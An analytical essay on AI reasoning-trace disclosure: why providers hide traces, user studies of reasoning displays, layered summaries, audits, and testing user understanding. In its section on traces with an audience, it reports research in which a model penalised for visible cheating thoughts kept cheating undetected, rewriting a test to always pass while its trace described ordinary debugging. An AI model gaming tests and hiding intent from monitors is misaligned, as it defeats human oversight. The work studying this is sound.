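OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published when o1-preview was released, explained why the company hid the model's traces from users. OpenAI wanted to monitor the traces, for example for signs that a model was manipulating the user. The model had to be free to write anything for this to work, so OpenAI couldn't train it to follow company policy in its traces, and it didn't want users to see the unvetted text that might result. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Willison took the latter to mean stopping rivals from training on the traces, and said he was "not at all happy" with the decision.

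OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the traces had disadvantages. To partly make up for them, it tried to teach the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. In the same post, it also published examples it had chosen of o1-preview's reasoning on several hard problems.

Anthropic first made the opposite choice. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) noted that the company's researchers had used contradictions between a model's thoughts and its statements to look for deception, but also warned that malicious users might study the traces to find ways past Claude's safeguards. Anthropic still encrypted passages that could be seriously harmful, such as some about weapons, and told the user that the rest of the thought process wasn't available. It expected to do this rarely.

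A year later, copying had become a larger concern. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's output. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic argues that copying also endangers the public, because copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

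These are one company's accusations against its competitors, but the reported effort suggests that traces are worth copying and that withholding them doesn't stop competitors from copying a model's abilities. Most of the exchanges targeted coding and tool use, which ordinary outputs reveal.

The risk of copying gives a provider a reason to hide nearly every trace, including a harmless one about Paris. Harmful content is a weaker reason for withholding everything, because if dangerous passages are as rare as Anthropic expected in 2025, the provider could remove them and show the rest.

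Limiting how many traces each account can open would help somewhat, because copying a model takes far more traces than the one a user needs to check an answer. But 24,000 accounts opening ten traces a day would collect 16 million in about 67 days, so the limit would have to come with good detection of fake accounts.

### Does seeing more help people judge?

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved problems in grade-school math, factual research and logic. From 140 candidate problems, they kept 27 that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats, so that people would compare the formats rather than the answers.

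To test whether people could find mistakes, the researchers planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in each of 42 traces from nine of these problems. Each participant saw one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, and either picked the faulty step or said there was none. For another problem, participants rated how much they would rely on the reasoning and how easy it was to understand. At the end, they chose the format they liked best.

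| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct traces | Planted errors located | Would rely on it (1 to 5) | Easy to understand (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 | 3.66 |
| Simple steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 | 4.12 |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 | 3.61 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 | 3.62 |
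| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 | 3.28 |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 | 3.08 |

People located the most planted errors, 95.5%, when the reasoning was shown as simple steps. They liked formats that set out a plan or broke the problem into parts, but located only 57.1% of the errors with their favorite, a plan followed by a solution. A provider that chose its display by asking users what they liked could therefore make errors harder to find.

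The results for subproblems fit this conclusion less well. People located 90.5% of the errors in that format, nearly as many as with simple steps, and most often chose it as the best format for locating errors. Lim and colleagues emphasize its high rate of false alarms, but chance could easily produce a gap as large as the one between 20.8% and 7.7%. Each person judged each format only once in this test, so those rates would be consistent with 5 false alarms out of 24 and 2 out of 26.

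The traces were also short and clean, averaging 3.79 steps. OpenAI doesn't return GPT-5's raw traces, so the "simple steps" were instead an explanation the model wrote in its output when the researchers asked it to think step by step. The study therefore supports plain layouts for short explanations, but offers much less support for giving people thousands of words of unedited reasoning.

Chen and colleagues worked with material closer to what an open panel would show. Their test set had 13 traces with 2,030 sentences in total, an average of about 156 each. Before designing their software, they surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, who read a trace containing errors and tried to find and explain them. Many found such traces too long, repetitive and badly organized. Four said they couldn't connect premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself, branched off or revised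 earlier steps. Nine people are too few to establish how common these problems are, but less experienced readers would probably not find the text easier.

People can also misread a trace they have read in full. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences influenced later ones. They took traces of simple math problems from two open-weight models, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model write the later sentence again. Then they showed 80 people with university degrees four earlier sentences and asked which one, if deleted, would change the later one. People were right 29% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. Neither a technical background nor experience with AI helped.

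In one example, the problem gives the length of a sprint as 60 meters, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model started on something else. A reader might instead pick the earlier sentence that mentions the 60 meters.

The test is rather strict, because a deletion may change only what the model writes next and not its answer. Someone could fail it and still notice a wrong multiplication. But it does measure how well people can read the reasoning as a record of how one thought led to another. Providers invite users to read it that way, and people seem to be very bad at it.

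### A summary with the text behind it

A provider can offer both a short summary and a long trace. In *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025), the reader starts with a one-sentence summary of each phase of the reasoning, such as defining the problem or checking the result. Clicking on a phase shows its parts, and clicking again shows the model's exact words. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro grouped and summarized the steps.

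Felder and colleagues compared two versions of this layered design with plain raw text. Eighteen people each read three traces, one in each format. In one trace, the model worked out how many years passed between a truce that expired in 1410 and a peace treaty in 1422, and 88.3% of the steps were spent checking and refining. Participants' median score for describing the model's strategy was 1.5 out of 2 with either layered version and 1 with the raw text. Participants also found the layered versions easier. One compared the raw trace to "a book without chapters", and 17 of the 18 preferred a layered version.

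But the layered versions didn't help people judge the answers. With the raw text, 17 of 18 correctly judged whether the model's answer was right, compared with 17 and 16 for the layered versions. The questions were easy, so there was almost no room to improve. Some participants also said the clearer organization made them more confident, which would be a problem if the trace were orderly but wrong.

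The design's main attraction for disclosure is that readers can check the summary. If each sentence in the Paris summary linked to its source passage, and the trace never mentioned the city's charm, the sentence about charm would have no passage to link to. Felder and colleagues acknowledge that the summarizing model may misinterpret the trace, which is partly why they link every group of steps to the original words.

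Links from the summary to the raw trace are less useful for catching omissions. A user who follows every link will see only the passages that the summarizer used, and the developer's hidden instruction might be in another part of the trace. The display could shade the parts of the trace that the summary doesn't cover, so that readers know where to look.

Chen and colleagues' software adds automatic error warnings to a similar layered view. It caught 80.1% of the faulty sentences in the test set, but only 30.6% of its warnings were correct. The researchers accepted the false alarms because a reader can check each warning against the text. Sixteen people who tried the software rated it 6.25 out of 7 for finding faulty steps, but the study had no comparison group that read plain text.

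A layered display is a good compromise for readers, but it doesn't address the fear of copying, because the full trace still has to be available. A provider could instead release only the passages behind each summary sentence and remove anything dangerous. That would give copiers less to work with and let users catch invented statements. But users would still depend on the provider to choose the passages, so they couldn't check for omissions.

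### Can a few readers protect the rest?

Even a trace shown in full may omit what decided the answer, as the hint experiments found, so the Paris user could read every word and still believe the wrong reason for the answer's length. Calling the trace "raw" might even strengthen that belief, because it suggests that the trace leaves nothing out.

The other limit is that few people will read the raw trace. Most Claude Code users apparently ignore even the summaries, and a full trace is much longer. Suppose 2% of users open the trace and a quarter of those notice an important omission in the summary. Then only five out of 1,000 users would learn of the omission this way.

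Supporters of access can reply that a few readers may be enough if they have the right expertise. An expert who compared thousands of summaries with their raw traces might discover that a summarizer regularly leaves out developers' instructions. If the provider then fixed the summarizer, every user would benefit, including those who never read a trace.

This is a strong argument for access, but it supports access for experts more than a button that shows everyone the raw reasoning. And a user can't tell from an expert's finding, or any other general figure, whether the summary on the screen has the fault.

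Researchers already do some of this work on the traces of open-weight models, but it reveals little about the summaries that users of ChatGPT or Claude see. Journalists can publicize a fault and press a company to fix it, though they would usually need a researcher's help to tell a recurring fault from an isolated one. Auditors are best placed if their contracts let them see both the trace and the summary. They would have to use test questions or get users' consent, because a trace often repeats what the user said in private.

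A 2026 review gives some idea of what outside experts can achieve. After discovering that it had accidentally used some models' traces in training, OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to the safety organization Redwood Research. The reviewer found that the draft lacked crucial information, and OpenAI added answers to the most important questions. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusions but still had to take some things on trust. OpenAI didn't publish the scale of the training because it was commercially sensitive, and its staff called one worrying possibility unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. The reviewer thought that a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting its evidence selectively would find the post "absolutely not convincing".

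The reviewer assessed OpenAI's report and the evidence in it, but did not read a large sample of traces. An audit of summaries would need more access. Its results would also have to be public, because a confidential report to the provider protects users only if the provider acts on it.

### When traces have an audience

Showing traces to the public could also make them less honest. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen. Users who can see traces will report troubling ones, and a company worried about lawsuits and its reputation may then train the model to write traces that "look safe". Developers could also cause this unintentionally, because they often train models on people's ratings of answers, and raters who can see the traces may prefer answers with pleasant traces.

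Strong pressure of this kind can make a model's cheating harder to detect from its trace. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks while a second model read its traces for signs of cheating. At first, the model often wrote openly that it planned to cheat, for example by skipping all the tests. The researchers then lowered its reward whenever the second model caught such a thought. The model cheated less often, but almost all of its remaining cheating went undetected. In one example, its trace described ordinary debugging, and then it changed a test so that the test would always pass.

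Someone who read that trace would form a false belief that no summarizer had caused. Access would have removed the summarizer as a source of deception, but the training would have added another, which comparing the summary with the trace wouldn't reveal.

However, Baker and colleagues penalized the traces directly, and a company could show traces to users without training on their complaints. Korbak and colleagues think that visible traces could help users report problems but could also lead to this kind of training, and they don't recommend for or against showing them to users.

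Later events suggest that hiding traces from users isn't enough to protect the traces. OpenAI had a policy against grading them during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company nevertheless did so in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear sign that the traces had become less useful for monitoring, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic made a similar mistake in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Neither company shows users these models' raw traces, so the accidents can't be explained by users seeing them.

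Redwood Research's reviewer adds that grading only a model's answers in training can also change its traces. The reviewer thinks this may well matter more than OpenAI's accidental grading of traces did. Public display is therefore only one of several pressures on a trace, and nobody seems to have measured its effect. Comparing models whose developers show the traces with models whose developers hide them would be hard to interpret, because the models would differ in many other ways.

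Still, this concern is the best argument for showing users a summary. A provider can make the summary polite and safe while leaving the trace unchanged, as OpenAI suggests. But the provider then keeps the more informative text and gives users only the version it has prepared. Outside auditors could check that version against the traces without making the traces public. Their contracts would need to let them publish error rates and recurring faults, even if they couldn't quote the traces.

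## What else would have to change besides the notice?

An auditor might find that users misread a panel even though its notice is accurate and easy to see. If the rest of the panel contradicts the notice, the disclosure fails the fourth part of the test for success, and a larger notice won't help. The provider then has to change the panel itself or replace it with something that makes no claim about how the model reached its answer.

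### A report instead of a monologue

Instead of the Paris summary's first-person monologue in the present tense, a provider could have the summarizer write a report. If the trace mentioned the developer's instruction, the panel might read:

> A second model wrote this summary of the answering model's notes. The answering model wrote that the question was simple and the fact well known. It wrote that it might mention the charm of Paris, and later that it would answer directly. [Left out: two sentences about instructions from the app's developer.]

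The reader no longer mistakes the narrator for the model that answered, and the past tense avoids suggesting that the reader is watching the model work. The bracket shows that the summary is incomplete and hints at why the answer is short. Each sentence also reports only what the model wrote. "The answering model wrote that the fact was well known" is true even if that thought had no effect on the answer, whereas "The fact is well known, so I'll be brief" gives a reason for the answer that may be false.

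If the trace never mentioned the instruction, the summarizer would have nothing to put in the bracket, and readers might mistake a panel without brackets for a complete explanation. The panel would still need the label "This may not show what decided the answer", but its text would no longer contradict the label.

Changing the voice is technically easy. Miller (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling*, tested seven rules for impersonal writing, starting with "No first person", on Claude Sonnet 4. In 390 programming conversations with the rules, the model used 33 human-like expressions, such as "I", apologies and greetings, compared with 1,233 in 390 conversations without them. The replies were 49% shorter with the rules, but Miller didn't check whether they had lost anything useful. One rule tells the model to replace hedges such as "it seems like" with words such as "unverified".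 A summarizer would have to apply that rule carefully, because readers need to know where doubt appeared in the trace.

It is less clear how much the new voice would change what readers believe. The review *Humanizing Machines* (2025) cites experiments in which first-person pronouns and emotive language made AI output seem more credible and less risky. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people held more than 2,000 conversations with chatbots and trusted a chatbot more when it was warm and seemed to understand their point of view.

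Other results suggest that pronouns matter little by themselves. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on an answer 92% of the time after either "I'm completely sure it's" or "With high certainty it's", and 4% of the time after either "I'm not sure, maybe it's" or "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analyzed responses from 815 people, most of whom read articles describing AI in either human-like or neutral terms. One version said that nobody understands how the models "think", and the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording had little or no immediate effect on readers' opinions about matters such as who is responsible when AI causes harm. But the articles were about AI, and the researchers asked about broad opinions, not about where a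 particular text came from.

First-person hedges improved people's accuracy in Kim, Liao and colleagues' medical experiment, while general hedges had no significant effect. A provider could therefore let a model write "I'm not sure" in its own answer and remove the "I" from a summary that a different model wrote. None of these experiments changed whether a reasoning panel was written in the first person, but a provider hardly needs an experiment to correct an "I" that refers to the wrong model.

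### An account that controls the result

Users can only read a summary, whatever voice it is written in. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) built a spreadsheet tool that lets users change a calculation by editing the account of it, described in *What It Wants Me To Say*.

In their example, a journalist has a table of astronauts' hours in space and lists of missions, and types "calculate average mission length". OpenAI's Codex model writes Python code for this, which the tool runs without showing it to the journalist. A conventional program then translates the code into numbered steps in plain language. One step divides the hours by the number of times "STS", the prefix for space shuttle missions, appears in the list.

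That step is wrong because counting "STS" finds only shuttle missions. Joseph Acaba spent 3,307 hours in space on two missions, one on the shuttle and one on a Soyuz, so his average should be 1,653.5 hours, but the step gives 3,307. The journalist notices the problem because astronauts with no shuttle missions get an empty cell. The journalist then rewrites the step to count the commas in the list and add one, and Codex writes new code from the edited steps.

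A summarizer might have described the faulty code as "dividing total hours by the number of missions", which sounds right and hides the mistake. The translation program can't do this, because its fixed rules make it include whatever the code counts. A bad translation would also tend to show up when a user sent the steps back, because the result would change. Liu and colleagues tested this by sending back the unedited steps for 126 requests from a benchmark and 191 from participants in their study. The output was the same about 85% of the time, so even this account doesn't fully control the result.

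Half of the study's 24 participants saw translated steps, and the other half got general advice on phrasing requests. The groups didn't differ significantly in how long they took or how many attempts they needed. But people who saw the steps gained more confidence and a greater sense of control.

Most reasoning displays can't work this way. Only the code produces the numbers in the spreadsheet, so an accurate account of the code covers everything that produced them. It doesn't explain why Codex wrote code to count "STS", and Liu and colleagues don't claim that it does. A chatbot's answer, by contrast, depends partly on the prompt and on processes inside the model that no text describes. If the Paris user could delete the remark about a well-known fact and have the model answer again, the developer's hidden instruction would still limit the answer to one sentence.

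If ordinary software can carry out the displayed steps, a provider could take the answer from them instead of from the model. For the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the interface could run the three divisions shown in the panel and take the answer, 21, from the last one. Terry and colleagues describe a coding assistant that lists the libraries, or ready-made pieces of code, that it will use to write an app. If the software blocked all other libraries, the list would be reliable because the assistant couldn't depart from it.

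### Helping users check the answer

People often open a reasoning panel to decide whether to believe the answer, and an account of the model's process may be the wrong thing to show them for that purpose. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer.

The main example is a maze. An AI says that there is a way through, and checking this without help means solving the maze. If the AI highlights a path, anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. The explanation has to fit the question, though. If the question is which of three exits is closest, the person needs the shortest path to each exit, not just a path to one. And if a highlighted path crosses a wall, the maze may still have a solution.

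Fok and Weld reviewed 29 experimental tasks in which people made decisions with an AI's advice and explanations. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five people and AI together did better than either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three they also did so when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves, already knowing the results, so the pattern may be less clear-cut.

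They accept that an unfaithful explanation can feel deceptive, but think that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. In the division example, the panel could show this:

$$1071 = 21 \cdot 51, \qquad 462 = 21 \cdot 22.$$

Since 51 and 22 have no common factor, 21 is the greatest common divisor. The user can confirm the answer this way no matter how the model found it. If the panel's heading were "How to check this answer" instead of "Thinking", the panel would make no claim about the model's process and so couldn't mislead anyone about it. For the Paris question, a link to an encyclopedia would also let the user check the answer without making any claim about how the model reached it.

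This doesn't help with every question. No short check can confirm advice about whether to change jobs, and even a good check is useless to someone who doesn't know enough to follow it. Companies that keep records of why an agent acted would still need an account of the process.

People also have to make the effort to check. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before accepting advice. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion or wait 30 seconds for it.

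| Share of choices of ingredient | No AI | Suggestion at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Making people think first reduced their reliance on wrong advice, but when the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people with no AI. It made almost no difference to accuracy over all the meals. People rated these designs more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though chance could explain those differences. For the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only people who enjoy mental effort improved significantly when the AI was wrong.

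Providers shouldn't copy the 30-second wait unchanged. The screen read "AI is processing the image", but the AI was simulated and nothing was being processed. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, people took even a five-second pause as a sign of care, so a staged delay could mislead them just as a staged monologue could. The three designs didn't differ significantly in their results, so a provider could use one of the others. It would still be sensible to reserve it for decisions with serious consequences, since few people would put up with answering first when they only wanted to know the capital of France.

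### Testing what users understand

European medicine law offers a model for testing whether a new panel works. The EU directive reproduced in *Labelling and Package Leaflet* requires the leaflet in a medicine box to reflect consultations with patients, so that it is "legible, clear and easy to use". The requirement has applied to newly authorized medicines since October 30, 2005.

The European Commission's 2009 guideline, which Kosovo's medicines agency, AKPPM (2025), has republished, explains one way to do it. An interviewer gives the leaflet to at least 20 people who might use the medicine and asks 12 to 15 questions, in random order and in different words from the leaflet's. Participants find the relevant passage, explain it in their own words and describe what they would do. At least 90% must find the information, and 90% of those must understand it:

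$$0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81.$$

In practice, at least 16 of the 20 participants have to get each question right. A company can't average the results across questions, so a leaflet that explains the dose perfectly still fails if it confuses too many participants about a dangerous side effect. The pass mark comes from this method, not from the law, which also allows other kinds of consultation.

Raynor (2013), in *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public*, used the same method on a document much like a reasoning summary. The document summarized how the European Medicines Agency had decided to approve a medicine, and Raynor tested it in four rounds of 10 people.

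A provider would need to change the leaflet test in two ways. The test checks whether people understand the text, but a user could understand the Paris summary and still be wrong about why the answer was short. The provider would therefore have to compare users' explanations with what happened, which it would know if it had planted the hidden instruction itself. The leaflet interviewer also asks people to look for information, which was the weakness of the study in the Cyberspace.com case. Participants should instead use the app normally first and answer questions afterwards.

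They might see the Paris answer with its summary, and the division problem in the version where software runs the steps. The provider could then ask:

| Question | Answer that passes |
|---|---|
| Who or what wrote the text about Paris? | A second model, using the first model's notes |
| Why was the answer about Paris so short? | The panel doesn't settle that, and an instruction that users can't see may be the reason |
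| Where did the number 21 come from? | The divisions in the panel |
| What would you do before relying on the answer about Paris? | A specific check, such as looking in an atlas |

The question about 21 is meant to catch people who distrust every panel, since they would get it wrong. The last question requires a specific check because Kim Sherwood, who assesses leaflets for Sweden's Medical Products Agency, warns in *User test* against questions that people can answer by saying they would talk to their doctor. "I'd double-check it" would be just as uninformative an answer about an AI panel.

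A reasonable pass mark would be for at least 80% of users to answer each question correctly. The provider should test at least 200 people, because with only 20, a question that 65% of users can answer would still reach that mark about one time in eight. It should also retest some of them after a few weeks of use, when they may have stopped noticing the label.

This is a hard standard for a notice to meet. Many people in Henestrosa and Kimmerle's first experiment couldn't identify what a notice had emphasized, so a provider would probably have to change the panel as well.

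Medicine leaflets also show how testing can fall short. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the Commission still found the language often too complex and the layout not always easy to use. One possible reason is that companies must follow an official template that fixes the headings and their order. Pander Maat, Lentz and Raynor (2015) point out in *How to Test Mandatory Text Templates* that nobody had tested this template with users. An AI company could make the same mistake if it tested many versions of a notice but never tested the heading above it, "Thinking".

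### Showing nothing

If a panel keeps failing, the provider could remove it. By default, Anthropic's newer models already return no readable reasoning to developers. The company says the main benefit is that answers start to arrive sooner, though developers still pay for the hidden reasoning. Removing the panel also keeps users from being misled by the account or trusting it without good reason.

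But users lose a chance to catch mistakes. Lim and colleagues point out that a trace can be faithful and still make errors hard to find. A reader can also spot a wrong multiplication in a text that misrepresents how the model reached its answer. In their experiment, people found far more of the planted errors when shown simple steps than when shown only a direct answer. Felder and colleagues criticize current interfaces for either dumping traces on users or hiding them, and their participants said that an organized view exposed redundant reasoning. People who supervise agents would lose more, since some Claude Code users read the summaries so they can stop the agent when it goes wrong.

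Even without the panel, users can still ask the model why it gave an answer. In Hao, Chen and colleagues' experiment, replies to such questions usually left out the real reason. A provider that hides its summaries because they mislead people would need to deal with such replies too, for example by training the model to respond that it can't reliably report its own reasons.

Anthropic is testing a setting between these extremes, which hides the reasoning but still shows the models' short progress updates. In Anthropic's example, the model writes that it is editing a file named auth.py to fix a program that never refreshes an expired login token. The update could be wrong, but the user can open the file and check. An agent that changes people's files should show at least this much, because someone may need to stop it. Users who ask for the capital of France would lose very little if the panel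 disappeared.
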